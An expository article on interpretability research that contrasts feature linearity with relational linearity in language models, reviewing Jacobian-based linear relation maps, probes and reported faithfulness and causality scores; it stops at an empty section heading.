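# Relational linearity and feature linearity in neural representations

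## What it means for a concept or a relation to be linear

Relational linearity and feature linearity are two claims about how neural networks represent information. Both come mainly from the study of language models, which predict the next piece of a text. Feature linearity is the claim that a property of the input, such as "is French" or "is past tense", corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal vectors. Relational linearity is the claim that a relation, such as "plays the instrument", acts as one simple map from the vector for any musician to the vector for that musician's instrument. Researchers often move from one claim to the other without comment. For instance, *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) presents relation maps as a way to apply the idea of linear concepts. Whether that step is justified depends on which versions of the two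 claims are meant, since each term covers several.

### Vectors, directions and maps

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a list of numbers called a hidden state, activation or representation. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models tested in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. We can picture each of these lists as an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The arrows v and 3v have different lengths but the same direction, and −v points the opposite way.

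The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so (2, 1) · (3, −1) = 6 − 1 = 5. For vectors of fixed length it is largest when they point the same way, and it is zero when they are perpendicular. The model itself uses dot products in its last step. Every token y in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, the unembedding g(y), and the token's score is the dot product of g(y) with the final hidden state h(x) of the text x. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

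P(y | x) ∝ exp( h(x) · g(y) )

The logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is therefore h(x) · (g(y₁) − g(y₂)). So the architecture imposes some linear structure at the final layer, and much of the theory starts from this equation.

A linear map multiplies a vector s by a matrix W. It preserves addition and scaling, and it sends the zero vector to zero. An affine map also adds a fixed offset b, giving Ws + b. Most papers use "linear" loosely for both. The offset cancels when we subtract one output from another, because (Ws₁ + b) − (Ws₂ + b) = W(s₁ − s₂). Yao, Li and Liu (2026) use this cancellation in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If we apply an affine change of coordinates to every hidden state, the difference between two states is multiplied by the matrix and does not depend on the offset.

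### Reading, writing and adding features

Feature linearity is usually called the linear representation hypothesis. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) states its additive form, in which a layer represents a set of features as a weighted sum of vectors, one per feature. This can be written as h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + …, where x₁ is the strength of the first feature and v₁ is its vector. The formula makes it easy to conflate three claims that can be tested separately.

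Calling a feature linear can mean any of three things. The first is that the dot product of the hidden state h with some vector w, the reading direction, gives the feature's strength, perhaps after adding a constant. A linear probe is a classifier trained on hidden states with known labels to find such a vector. The second is that adding some vector v, the writing direction, to h changes the feature and leaves specified other features alone. The third is that features combine by addition and scaling, so that the state for a French sentence in the past tense is the French vector plus the past-tense vector, each scaled by its own strength.

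A concept can be read linearly even when no single vector changes its value in every case. Suppose a network stores two verbs in two dimensions, with the present tenses at (0, 0) and (0, 1) and the past tenses at (1, 5) and (1, −4), respectively. The first coordinate is 0 for both present tenses and 1 for both past tenses, so the direction (1, 0) separates them perfectly. Yet the step from present to past is (1, 5) for one verb and (1, −5) for the other. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, draw the same distinction for image models: a probe may separate the classes of a concept even though no consistent direction can be used to manipulate it. They also distinguish a weaker and a stronger version of the claim that a concept has a consistent direction. The weaker version requires the steps to share a line but lets their lengths differ. The stronger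 version, which they call additive, requires every step to be the same vector.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) sorted earlier work into three senses of "linear representation". In the subspace sense, the differences between matched pairs, such as "woman" minus "man" and "queen" minus "king", all lie along one line. In the measurement sense, a linear probe recovers the probability that a concept takes a given value. In the intervention sense, adding a suitable vector changes the concept without changing other concepts. Park and colleagues note that it is not clear in advance how the three senses are related, and they prove a connection for the final layer.

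The measurement half has a short proof. Suppose that g("queen") − g("king"), g("woman") − g("man") and all other such differences are positive multiples of one vector γ. Given that the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log odds of "queen" are h · (g("queen") − g("king")), which equals α(h · γ) for some positive α. So γ is a reading direction for every pair, though α may vary from pair to pair.

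For intervention, Park and colleagues use pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", whose hidden states differ in the target concept but agree on every concept that can vary independently of it. If the differences between paired hidden states all point along one vector λ, then λ · γ is positive for the target concept's reading direction γ, and λ · γ′ is zero for the reading direction γ′ of any independent concept. Adding a positive multiple of λ to a hidden state therefore raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of French over English.

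λ and γ need not be the same vector. Suppose the reading direction for gender is (1, 0) and the one for language is (1, 1). A writing direction for gender must have a positive dot product with the first and a zero dot product with the second, such as (1, −1). Adding the reading direction (1, 0) instead would shift the language score as well. Park and colleagues show that the two can coincide under an inner product (a generalised dot product) that makes independent concepts perpendicular, and they estimate such an inner product from the unembeddings of LLaMA-2. Yao and colleagues take the difference between reading and writing vectors further. If one doubles the scale of the first coordinate of every hidden state, the first entry of a writing vector doubles, but the first entry of a reading vector must halve to keep the readout the same. The two are therefore different kinds of object, although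 a computer stores both as a list of d numbers.

Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, object that these theorems cover only concepts with two values that a pair of single tokens can mark. Truth is not such a concept, since no single token makes "The earth is flat" false. Even a good pair is ambiguous, since "king" and "queen" differ not only in gender but also in first letter and playing-card rank. The proofs also apply only to the final layer, which the softmax formula describes. This restriction matters more for relations, because work on them usually takes the subject's hidden state from a middle layer.

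Park's three senses leave out the claim about how features combine. In an informal note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), Chris Olah admits that his group's earlier, much-cited definition conflated two ideas. One is that each feature is one-dimensional, a single direction. The other is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that they combine by addition and a feature grows more intense as its vector gets longer. Olah considers the second idea deeper. He argues that most interpretability work could adapt with little change if features turned out to have several dimensions, but that researchers would have to start over if features did not add and scale.

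On this account, a multidimensional feature can still be linear. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Each point on the circle defines a ray from the origin (or from some shifted zero point). Moving outward along the ray strengthens the feature, while moving around the circle changes its meaning, so "Tuesday" on its own still has a direction. Olah considers also requiring that a linear function be able to recover a feature's intensity, up to some noise, but does not commit to this. Many experimenters treat this property, which probes test, as the definition of linear representation, so two people may agree that a concept "is linear" and have quite different evidence in mind.

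Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, conclude that claims of linearity are well defined only relative to a model, a location within it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. One of their examples is a network that had learned the board game Othello. Linear probes for "white stone" against "black stone" reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, but when the feature was redefined as "my stone" against "your stone", probes of the same network reached 99%. Sonthalia and colleagues show the dependence on data. They tested 46 image models on the step from "two" to "three" in four sorts of picture, including handwritten digits and raised fingers. They could detect a consistent direction within each sort of picture in every case, but a direction from one sort carried over detectably to another in only 46.9% of cases.

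### The ladder of relational claims

A relational claim concerns facts with three parts: a subject, a relation and an object. For example, (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet) and (Carol Jantsch, plays the instrument, tuba) share a relation. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, gave this idea its current form for language models, building on earlier work by Paccanaro and Hinton. Let s be the hidden state at the last token of the subject, at some intermediate layer, and let o be the final hidden state from which the model predicts the object. The computation between s and o is long and highly non-linear. The question is whether, for a fixed relation, a much simpler function gives nearly the same result.

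The simplest candidate is translation, o = s + b, which adds the same relation vector b to every subject vector s. Word analogies such as king − man + woman = queen use this scheme. Its weakness is that it cannot map two different subject vectors to the same point, which matters when many subjects share an object. Miles Davis and Louis Armstrong both played the trumpet, but their hidden states differ, and adding b to both preserves that difference. At best, both results are close enough to the trumpet vector for the model to predict that token.

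Paccanaro and Hinton used the linear form, o = Ws, and called it linear relational embedding (LRE). Unlike a translation, a matrix can map different subjects to the same output. For example, W does this for Davis and Armstrong if the difference between their vectors lies along directions that W sends to zero. A purely linear map has no constant term, which would add the same vector to the output for every subject.

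The affine form, o = Ws + b, includes the other two: it is a translation when W is the identity, and linear when b is zero. Recent papers use "LRE" to mean this form, usually with W and b estimated from the model's derivatives. The affine form is also preferable because s and o come from different layers, and an affine relation remains affine under any invertible affine change of coordinates in either layer, with a new W and b. A translation generally does not remain a translation, since it requires both layers to use the same coordinates.

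Some claims are weaker than exact equality and concern only what the model would output. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) requires the affine map to match o only in the components that affect the scores of the tokens of interest, but for every possible text in the subject's place. This is enough to determine the probabilities of those tokens relative to one another. Valer and colleagues test one such claim, that a linear function of the subject's state reproduces the model's whole distribution over a short list of answers, such as "past", "present" and "future".

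The weakest criterion is that the affine map and the model have the same most probable token. If the model gives "trumpet" a probability of 0.9 and the map gives it 0.4, with "guitar" next at 0.3, the top tokens match even though the probabilities differ widely. As Valer and colleagues point out, a match in the distribution implies a match in the top token, but not the reverse. Most published results use this weakest criterion. The standard measure is faithfulness, which Hernandez and colleagues define as how often the map's top token equals the model's, counting only the first token of the object. They evaluate it on facts that the model gets right, so the model's answer is also the true object. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, score every fact in the dataset, including those the model gets wrong, so a map can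 count as faithful for reproducing the model's mistake.

How demanding each rung is depends on the relation. If every subject had the same object, one could set W to zero and let b point to that object, and the map would succeed without using the subject. Valer and colleagues devised a score to catch such trivial cases. A rough guide to the difficulty is the number of subjects per object, meaning how many subjects share an object on average. Rohweder and colleagues found values from 1.0 to 189 among 28 relations in the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues. "Father of" is near the bottom because few people in a list share a father. The relation that places landmarks on continents has the highest value because all the landmarks share a handful of continents.

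### One vector or one map

The two families of claim differ in logical form. Side by side, in their simplest versions, they are:

- Feature: there is a vector w such that, for every input, w · h is the strength of the feature.
- Relation: there are a matrix W and an offset b such that, for every subject, Ws + b is the representation of that subject's object.

A feature claim concerns one property of one representation, such as "is French", and doesn't require a second thing for the French text to be related to. A relational claim concerns pairs of representations, a subject's and an object's, and a single map that must work for every pair. The writing claim also involves pairs, such as the "he" and "she" sentences of Park and colleagues, but those are two states of the same kind, at the same place in the network, that differ in one respect. In a relational pair such as Miles Davis and the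 trumpet, the subject and object are different things, and their vectors come from different layers.

The relational claim requires a single map to work for every subject. If each subject could have its own matrix, the claim would be trivial, because for any nonzero s and any o, the matrix osᵀ/(s · s) takes s exactly to o. Even with a single map, a good fit to known pairs may mean little. In d dimensions, an affine map can exactly fit d + 1 subjects in general position, whatever their objects are. With d = 4,096, that is more subjects than any of the 28 relations contains, the largest having 994. The claim is therefore meaningful only for subjects that were not used to find the map.

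A direction and a relation's matrix also differ in size. In Llama-3.1-8B, a direction has 4,096 numbers and a relation's matrix has nearly 17 million. The feature claim involves one number per input, while exact relational linearity requires 4,096 numbers per subject and top-token agreement requires far less. It is therefore hard to say which claim is stronger. Yao and colleagues state a general rule that two representation claims about different kinds of mathematical object may both be correct without supporting one another, unless someone supplies an explicit map between the objects.

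A relation map might yield concept directions, and concept directions might yield a relation map, but neither is guaranteed. Suppose a relation map takes s, the hidden state for Miles Davis, to "trumpet". The score it gives that token, (Ws + b) · g("trumpet"), is the dot product of s with a fixed vector, plus a constant. That vector looks like a direction for "plays the trumpet", and it may detect the property. But adding it to a hidden state might not produce the property, and it might not combine additively with the vectors for other features. Conversely, suppose the hidden state for Miles Davis is a sum of concept vectors, including one for "plays the trumpet" and another for "born in Illinois". A matrix might extract his instrument and discard his birthplace, but the sum doesn't guarantee that the same matrix would work for every other musician.

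## How well linear maps reproduce relations in trained language models

Most of the evidence that language models handle relations linearly comes from a method that Hernandez and colleagues introduced in 2023, and from later attempts to repeat, simplify or replace it. Researchers who disagree about what relation maps imply for concept directions can mostly accept the measurements. An affine map reproduces some relations almost perfectly and others hardly at all, and researchers still dispute why it fails on the second group.

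### Estimating a relation map from derivatives

The obvious way to find W and b for a relation is to collect many subjects and objects and fit a regression. Hernandez and colleagues instead extract the map from the model's own computation. Fix a relation, such as "plays the instrument", and write F(s) for the model's own computation from s to o. F is non-linear, but any smooth function looks nearly straight close up. Near a particular subject s₀,

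F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of F at s₀. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate of change of the i-th number in o with respect to the j-th number in s. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives Js + (F(s₀) − Js₀), which has the affine form Ws + b.

This approximation is a tangent at one subject, and there is no guarantee that it is any good for another. To get a map for the whole relation, Hernandez and colleagues average over eight subjects:

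1. Choose eight subject–object pairs. For each subject, write a prompt that gives the other seven pairs as worked examples and then stops just before the object, as in "Miles Davis plays the".
2. Run the model on each prompt. Record the hidden state sᵢ at the last token of the subject and the final state F(sᵢ).
3. Compute the Jacobian Jᵢ at each sᵢ.
4. Let W be the average of the eight Jacobians, and let b be the average of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ.
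5. Multiply W by a constant β, so that the finished map is LRE(s) = βWs + b.

Suppose F(s) equals Ws + b plus an error. If the error and its derivative both average to zero over subjects, the averages in step 4 recover W and b, given enough examples.

In practice, the averaged Jacobian underestimates how much the output changes from one subject to another, and step 5 corrects for this. Hernandez and colleagues measured the true change by moving in a straight line from one subject's hidden state to another's and adding up the true derivatives along the way. It was about 2.5 times what W predicted for "plays pro sport" and about 4.2 times for "country capital city". They attribute this to layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, so that a change in the length of the input does not carry through to the output. As a result, the Jacobian can predict the direction of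 a change correctly but get its size wrong.

Each language model has a single β, which is 2.25 for GPT-J, the six-billion-parameter model behind most of the results. Raising β from 1 to 2.25 increases average faithfulness over all relations from 0.43 to 0.59. With β = 0, the map gives the same answer for every subject, and faithfulness is still 0.17.

Rohweder and colleagues give a helpful way to see why scaling works. They rewrite the map as the average output for the eight reference subjects, plus a term for how the new subject differs from them. If the second term is too small, the average dominates and nearly every subject gets the same object. (Their version also recomputes the offset whenever β changes, whereas Hernandez and colleagues scale only Ws.)

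### Faithfulness and causality

The first test of a map is its faithfulness on new subjects. For instance, we apply the map to the hidden state for a musician who was not among the eight and check whether "guitar" is the top prediction, as it is when the whole model runs.

A map could pass this test even if the model made no use of the information that the map reads. The second test, causality, therefore runs the map backwards. Suppose we want GPT-J to say that Miles Davis plays the guitar. Take the final state o that the model produces for Davis and the final state o′ that it produces for a guitarist, such as Cat Stevens. If the map is right, the two subjects' hidden states differ by roughly

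Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

The offset cancels out of the calculation of Δs, and Hernandez and colleagues also leave out β because they found that the larger edit works better. They add Δs to Davis's hidden state, run the rest of the model as usual, and count a success if its top token is now "guitar".

The edit uses a pseudoinverse of W, which keeps only the directions to which W responds most. W⁻¹ is useless here because W barely responds to most input directions, so its inverse magnifies them enormously and noise dominates the edit. The number of directions kept varies by relation, from 17 for the gender of a name to 243 for antonyms.

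They also compare the edit with a direct transplant, which replaces Davis's hidden state with that of Stevens. The transplant should be the upper limit for edits of this kind, and on the relations they plot, the edit's results stay close to it across layers. Two further controls replace the subject's hidden state with a representation of the answer, either the final state o′ or the unembedding of "guitar". Their results differ from the edit's, so the edit is not simply writing the answer where the subject was. However, an edit counts as successful if the instrument changes, and they do not systematically check that other facts about Davis, such as his birthplace, stay the same.

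### What the maps recovered and where they failed

The dataset contains more than 10,000 facts across 47 relations, of which 26 are factual, 8 involve common sense, 6 are linguistic and 7 capture biases, such as the gender a model associates with an occupation. For each relation, Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and the size of the pseudoinverse that gave the best causality, then averaged the results over 24 random draws of the eight examples. Faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half the relations. Scores varied widely between relations, as this selection from GPT-J shows.

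| Relation | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| adjective → comparative | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| verb → past tense | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| country → capital city | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| athlete → sport | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| musician → instrument | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| country → currency | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| company → headquarters | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| person → father | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| company → CEO | 0.06 | 0.31 |

Their main example of failure is the "company CEO" relation. When prompted, GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods they tried exceeded 6% at any layer. They conclude that the model must use a more complicated, non-linear procedure for such relations. The linear methods tend to do worst on relations whose objects are the names of people or companies, and they suggest that the model may have too many possible answers to encode linearly at a single layer.

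Causality is higher than faithfulness for almost every relation, with an average of 0.81 against 0.59. This is presumably partly because the layer and rank were chosen to maximise causality. The causality test is also easier to pass, because the model's own non-linear layers still process the edited hidden state. The edit only has to push the hidden state into a region from which the model outputs "guitar", and it can do that even if the map describes the model's computation rather badly. So the 0.98 for currencies is good evidence that the model's answer depends on the directions the map identifies, but weaker evidence that F is close to affine. Across relations, the two scores have a correlation of 0.84, or 0.74 if the layer and rank are chosen for faithfulness instead.

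Comparisons with baselines help show why the maps work. The identity baseline applies the unembeddings directly to s, which tests whether the subject's hidden state already points towards the object's token. The translation baseline adds the average of o − s to each s, which tests whether a relation needs a matrix. A third baseline applies the derivative method to the input embedding, the vector a token has before the first layer. If this did well, the map could be using only the subject's name, without the information that early layers add about the subject. The derivative method at an intermediate layer beat all three baselines in every category of relation.

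It also beat the fourth baseline, a linear regression fitted to eight subject–object pairs. Both methods see the same number of examples, so the comparison isolates the value of the derivatives. However, eight pairs are far too few to determine a matrix with millions of entries, so the result shows only that derivatives help a great deal when data are scarce. It doesn't show how well a regression would do with thousands of pairs, and much of the later argument depends on that.

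The scores are fairly stable under changes in the set-up. Four ways of asking for a capital city gave scores between 0.84 and 0.87. The maps did about as well on hidden states taken from a prompt that contained only the subject's name, and most relations gained little from using more than five examples. The choice of layer matters more. For "plays the sport of", faithfulness stays high from layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J and then drops sharply. The drop does not occur if the prompt has no words between the athlete and the sport. Hernandez and colleagues infer that the later layers replace information about the subject with information about the next word, which in the ordinary prompt is "plays" rather than "basketball".

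A linear map can recover a fact even when a misleading prompt makes the model get it wrong. One prompt included the false statement that the capital of England is Oslo twice, then had GPT-J complete the same sentence a third time. On 11,891 prompts like this, covering many relations, the model's top token was correct 2% of the time. The relation map, applied to the last mention of the subject, gave the correct object 54% of the time.

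GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B gave broadly similar results. The scores for individual relations correlate at 0.85 between GPT-J and GPT-2-XL and at 0.71 between GPT-J and LLaMA-13B, so largely the same relations are easy or hard across these models. In October 2026, Rohweder and colleagues repeated the procedure on the much newer OLMo-3-7B and got 87.5% for capital cities and 7.5% for fathers, almost exactly the GPT-J figures. They chose the layer and β on the same subjects that they scored, so their numbers are somewhat inflated.

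Scoring only the first token of the object also inflates the scores for some relations. The dataset has 69 universities but only 37 distinct first tokens for GPT-J, because so many names begin with "University". Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo-3-7B gave "University" as its answer for 54 of 91 people, and a map that does the same captures very little about where anyone studied. GPT-J's score of 0.64 on this relation is therefore much weaker evidence of linearity than it appears. Shared first tokens should have made the father relation easier too, since the 968 fathers have only 400 distinct first tokens, but the map still scored poorly on it.

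### Morphology without an offset

In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) compared the full affine map βWs + b with Ws alone, the form that Paccanaro and Hinton originally proposed. They built derivative-based maps in GPT-J for 38 of the 40 relations in the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 50 word pairs per relation.

For 14 morphological relations, such as "child" to "children" or "invest" to "investment", the matrix alone was 90% faithful and the full map 95%. For the remaining relations, which cover word meanings and encyclopedic facts, the figures were 40% and 61%. An added vector without the matrix could not reproduce morphology, but it did well on many of the relations for which the offset mattered most.

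This may be because the offset supplies what all the answers have in common. Every answer to "what colour is it?" is a colour, so a constant vector can push the output towards colour words whatever the subject is. Plurals have no such shared content. "Children" has more in common with "child" than with "societies", so the matrix has to produce the answer. Results from Llama-7b in other languages fit this explanation. On plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone scored 56% and the full map 68%. On the colours of things, the matrix alone scored 19%, adding the offset to the subject with no matrix scored 45%, and the full map scored 70%.

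The 90% figure is based on first-token scoring, which can count a copy of the input as a match. When Xia and Kalita inspected the top tokens from the matrix alone, all 42 plurals they counted were the full, correct form. For nouns in "-ness", only 7 were the full form and 35 were the bare stem. If the map takes "righteous" to "righteous", and the model also begins "righteousness" with the token "righteous", the output is scored as correct even though the map has done little more than copy its input. Xia and Kalita also did not test causality, relying instead on the correlation that Hernandez and colleagues found between the two measures.

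### Two limits on generalisation

McCoy, Webb and Leshinskaya (2025), in *Non-linear relational composition in large language models*, report that the choice of subjects used to estimate a relation map affects how well it generalises. If F were exactly affine, its Jacobian would be the same at every subject, so it would not matter which eight were used. They attribute the limits on generalisation to two factors: how accurately the model retrieves the facts and how similar the entities are in meaning. Combinations that the model retrieves well generalise better than those it retrieves with uncertainty or gets wrong. An earlier version of the work, *Relational composition during attribute retrieval in GPT is not purely linear*, used GPT-J and gave the example of "has colour". For that relation, we should expect a map estimated from bananas and lemons to do better on limes than on fire engines.

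The second factor is what we would expect if the function were curved, because a tangent is accurate near the point where it touches the curve and gets worse with distance. McCoy and colleagues conclude that relational composition in these models depends non-linearly on what is being combined. They compare it with human judgements of adjectives, where what the adjective contributes also depends on the noun. The first factor is harder to interpret. Uncertain facts may involve a different computation, or they may have close runners-up, so that a small error in the map can change the top token. This may be connected to Rohweder and colleagues' finding that, in OLMo-3-7B, faithfulness tends to be higher for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training documents (rank correlation 0.46).

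### A trained probe and its controls

All these results rest on derivatives at a handful of subjects. Valer and colleagues instead take a sentence and a question about it, such as "What is the tense of the previous sentence?", and record the probability that the model gives to each permitted answer. They then train a linear function of the sentence's own hidden state, computed without the question, to reproduce those probabilities. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The "subject" here is a whole sentence rather than a person or a place, but the claim under test is still that, for a fixed query, one linear function should work for every input.

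They ran this probe on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B with four datasets of 8,000 to 10,000 sentences. The questions were about the language of a sentence (20 options), its tense (3), whether it states a fact or an opinion (2) and whether it is true (2). They used 80% of each dataset for training and the rest for testing.

Such a probe could look good for uninteresting reasons, and they included several checks. One is a control probe trained on shuffled data, so that each sentence's hidden state is paired with the answers to some other sentence. This shows how far one can get from the overall frequency of the answers. Another is their score for near-constant answers, which a probe could match while ignoring the sentence. It uses entropy H, scaled so that it is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 1 when all answers are equally likely:

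collapse = 1 − H(average distribution) + average of H(each distribution)

A model scores 1 if it always predicts "past" with certainty (1 − 0 + 0) or always spreads its probability evenly (1 − 1 + 1). It scores 0 if it gives each answer equally often and always with certainty (1 − 1 + 0). Low values therefore mean that the probe has some variation to explain.

The results below are for the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. F1 measures agreement with the model's top answer, and a perfect match scores 1.

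| Question | F1, probe | F1, shuffled | KL, probe | KL, shuffled | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 2.04 | 0.46 |
| Tense | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Fact or opinion | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Truth | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

In Llama, a linear function of the sentence alone closely approximates the model's whole distribution over the answers on all four questions. On the fact-or-opinion question, Llama's answers agree with the human labels no better than a constant guess would. The probe matches Llama's answers at 0.88 but the labels at only 0.63, so it has learned to predict the model's answers, including the mistaken ones.

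The results for Gemma-2-2B are more mixed. The probe's F1 is at least 0.90 for tense and truth, but the KL divergences are 0.23 and 0.42, roughly ten times Llama's. For language, the F1 falls to 0.62 and the divergence is 2.19. For fact or opinion, Gemma gives nearly the same answer to everything (its collapse score is 0.91), so the probe's F1 of 0.50 is little evidence either way.

The choice of criterion strongly affects how an ordinary linear classifier compares with the probe. Valer and colleagues trained a support vector machine, which learns only the model's top answer, on the same Llama data. Its F1 scores were almost as good as the probe's, at 0.98, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.93 for the four questions in order. Its KL divergences were far worse, at 0.79, 0.76, 0.17 and 0.43.

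Language and tense are already easy to read in the early layers of both models. Truth in both models, and the distinction between fact and opinion in Llama, become readable gradually and are easiest to read in the middle layers. In the last layers, the KL divergence often rises again, slightly in Llama and more clearly in Gemma.

Rewording the question had little effect on Llama's scores. Asking about the language of a sentence in English, Italian, Spanish and Chinese gave F1 scores of 0.98, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.97 at the middle layer. Replacing "True/False" with "Valid/Invalid" or "Yes/No" moved the score for truth only from 0.94 to 0.93. Gemma's scores varied more. Its score for language dropped from 0.62 to 0.51 when the question was in Italian or Spanish. For truth, the wording had a large effect in its early layers but hardly any by the middle, where the three versions gave 0.90, 0.91 and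 0.92.

On the same datasets, the derivative method performed similarly to the probe only on truth, where it was slightly worse for Llama and slightly better for Gemma. On the other questions it failed to approximate either model, and on Gemma's language question it answered "Arabic" and "Swahili" disproportionately often. Valer and colleagues describe the Jacobian approximation as crude and conclude that it misses existing linear structure.

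The comparison was uneven because the derivative method had 5 examples and the probe had thousands. The two methods also used different prompts, which led the models to answer differently. The search for the best β stopped at 5.0 and selected that value in four of the eight cases, so a better value may well lie above the range. Xia and Kalita chose a β of 7 for GPT-J. These problems don't change the basic finding that a relation can be linearly readable from the subject even when a standard relation map scores badly on it.

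### Non-linear computation or a weak estimator

Hernandez and colleagues take the 6% for "company CEO" as a sign that the model computes the answer non-linearly, but a good affine map may exist that their method did not find. One map that works on new subjects is enough to show that a relation is linearly decodable. A failed map doesn't show that the relation is not linear, because some other choice of W and b might still work.

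The estimator is suspect because it can fail even when a linear map fits the data. Suppose that a subject's hidden state is a single number s, and that F(s) equals s between −1 and 1, stays at −1 below that range, and stays at 1 above it. Suppose also that all the actual subjects lie at −2 or 2. The derivative is zero at both points, so the derivative method returns W = 0, and multiplying by β leaves it at zero. Yet the rule "answer A if s is positive, otherwise B" is always right, and the map 0.5s even reproduces both outputs exactly. Real models are not this extreme, but milder flattening would also produce the underestimated slopes that made β necessary.

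The example also shows how both sides could be right, because F is non-linear (it has two corners) and the answer is still linearly readable. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, describe a similar combination in a one-layer transformer. Each subject's embedding is a linear combination of vectors for its attributes, and a small non-linear network selects the one that matches the relation. A Jacobian describes what the model does near particular subjects, whereas a trained probe tests whether any linear function of s predicts the answer, and may find one that the model never uses. Hernandez and colleagues regard this as a reason to prefer their approach, because a map with no training step cannot learn to solve the task by itself. Valer and colleagues have not yet tested whether their probes can steer a model, so their work has no counterpart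 to the causality test.

Some relations still score low with better estimators. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) trained linear classifiers on 70 relations in 11 models and scored them on subjects that the classifiers had not seen. Some relations that the models recalled well were still hard to read linearly. Mehri and Schütze then invented new relations by relabelling the answers to old ones, so that every place in Europe went with "crab" and every place in Asia with "zebra". They fine-tuned each model on some of the places and tested it on the rest. Within each model, the classifier's accuracy before fine-tuning correlated with success on the new relation at 0.87 to 0.92. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, how often the subjects appeared in pretraining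 text, and the numbers of answers and training subjects. This correlation would be hard to explain if low scores were only noise from a bad estimator.

That is the best evidence so far that some of the variation between relations is real, but it doesn't settle whether the poorly read relations are non-linear. Mehri and Schütze compress each hidden state to the 16 directions along which the subjects vary most. This would discard an answer stored linearly along a direction with less variation, so a low score could simply mean that the answer is not prominent. That would fit the "entity lens" of Rohweder and colleagues, which predicts a relation's faithfulness from what the model is already likely to output about a subject before any question is asked.

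Neither kind of trained probe can test the hardest cases. A classifier needs several subjects for every answer, and Mehri and Schütze require at least five, which excludes "company CEO". For that relation, one would have to train a full map into the output space and test it on unseen companies. But GPT-J correctly names the chief executives of fewer than a hundred companies, which is far too few to determine a matrix of that size without strong assumptions about its form, so for now the 6% is compatible with either explanation.

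## The view that a linear relation map gives concept directions

The strongest case for moving from relations to concepts is one line of algebra. Suppose that the affine map Ws + b gives the object's hidden state for every subject, and let u be the unembedding of one object. The score of that object is

u · (Ws + b) = (Wᵀu) · s + u · b

Wᵀ, the transpose of W, is W with its rows and columns exchanged. On the left, we send the subject through the map and compare the result with the token. On the right, we send the token back through the transposed map and compare the result with the subject. Neither W nor u depends on the subject, so Wᵀu is a fixed vector and u · b is a constant. Wᵀu is therefore a reading direction for "has this object under this relation". If a relation is affine, there is such a direction for each of its objects.

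For example, suppose subjects have three dimensions and objects have two. Let W have the rows (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −1), and let b = (0, 0.5). The unembedding of "trumpet" is (1, 0) and that of "guitar" is (0, 1). For the subject s = (1, 2, 1), Ws is (3, 1) and Ws + b is (3, 1.5), so trumpet scores 3 and guitar scores 1.5. The reading directions give the same scores. The reading direction for trumpet is (1, 0, 2). Its dot product with s is 3, and the constant is 0. The reading direction for guitar is (0, 1, −1). Its dot product with s is 1, and the constant 0.5 brings the score to 1.5.

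The algebra gives a direction for the score of "trumpet", but not quite for the yes-or-no property of whether the model answers "trumpet", because that also depends on the other instruments' scores. Suppose that the subject is a single number s and that three instruments score s, 0.5 and −s. The second instrument has the highest score when s is between −0.5 and 0.5, so no single cut-off on s separates its players from everyone else. Its reading direction is zero because its score is constant. For each pair of objects, however, an affine map always gives a direction, Wᵀ(u₁ − u₂), for the log odds of one against the other.

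Real relation maps are only approximate, and what we can conclude from them depends on the kind of approximation. If the map's output is always within ε of the true object state, the score read from the subject is off by at most ε times the length of u. If the map only matches the model's top token, we get a linear rule for predicting that token, but no guarantee about the scores. The scaling factor β, which Hernandez and colleagues needed to make their maps faithful, matters less here because multiplying W by β changes the length of Wᵀu but not its direction. A map with a badly chosen β can therefore still give the right direction with the wrong cut-off.

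### Reading an object and changing it

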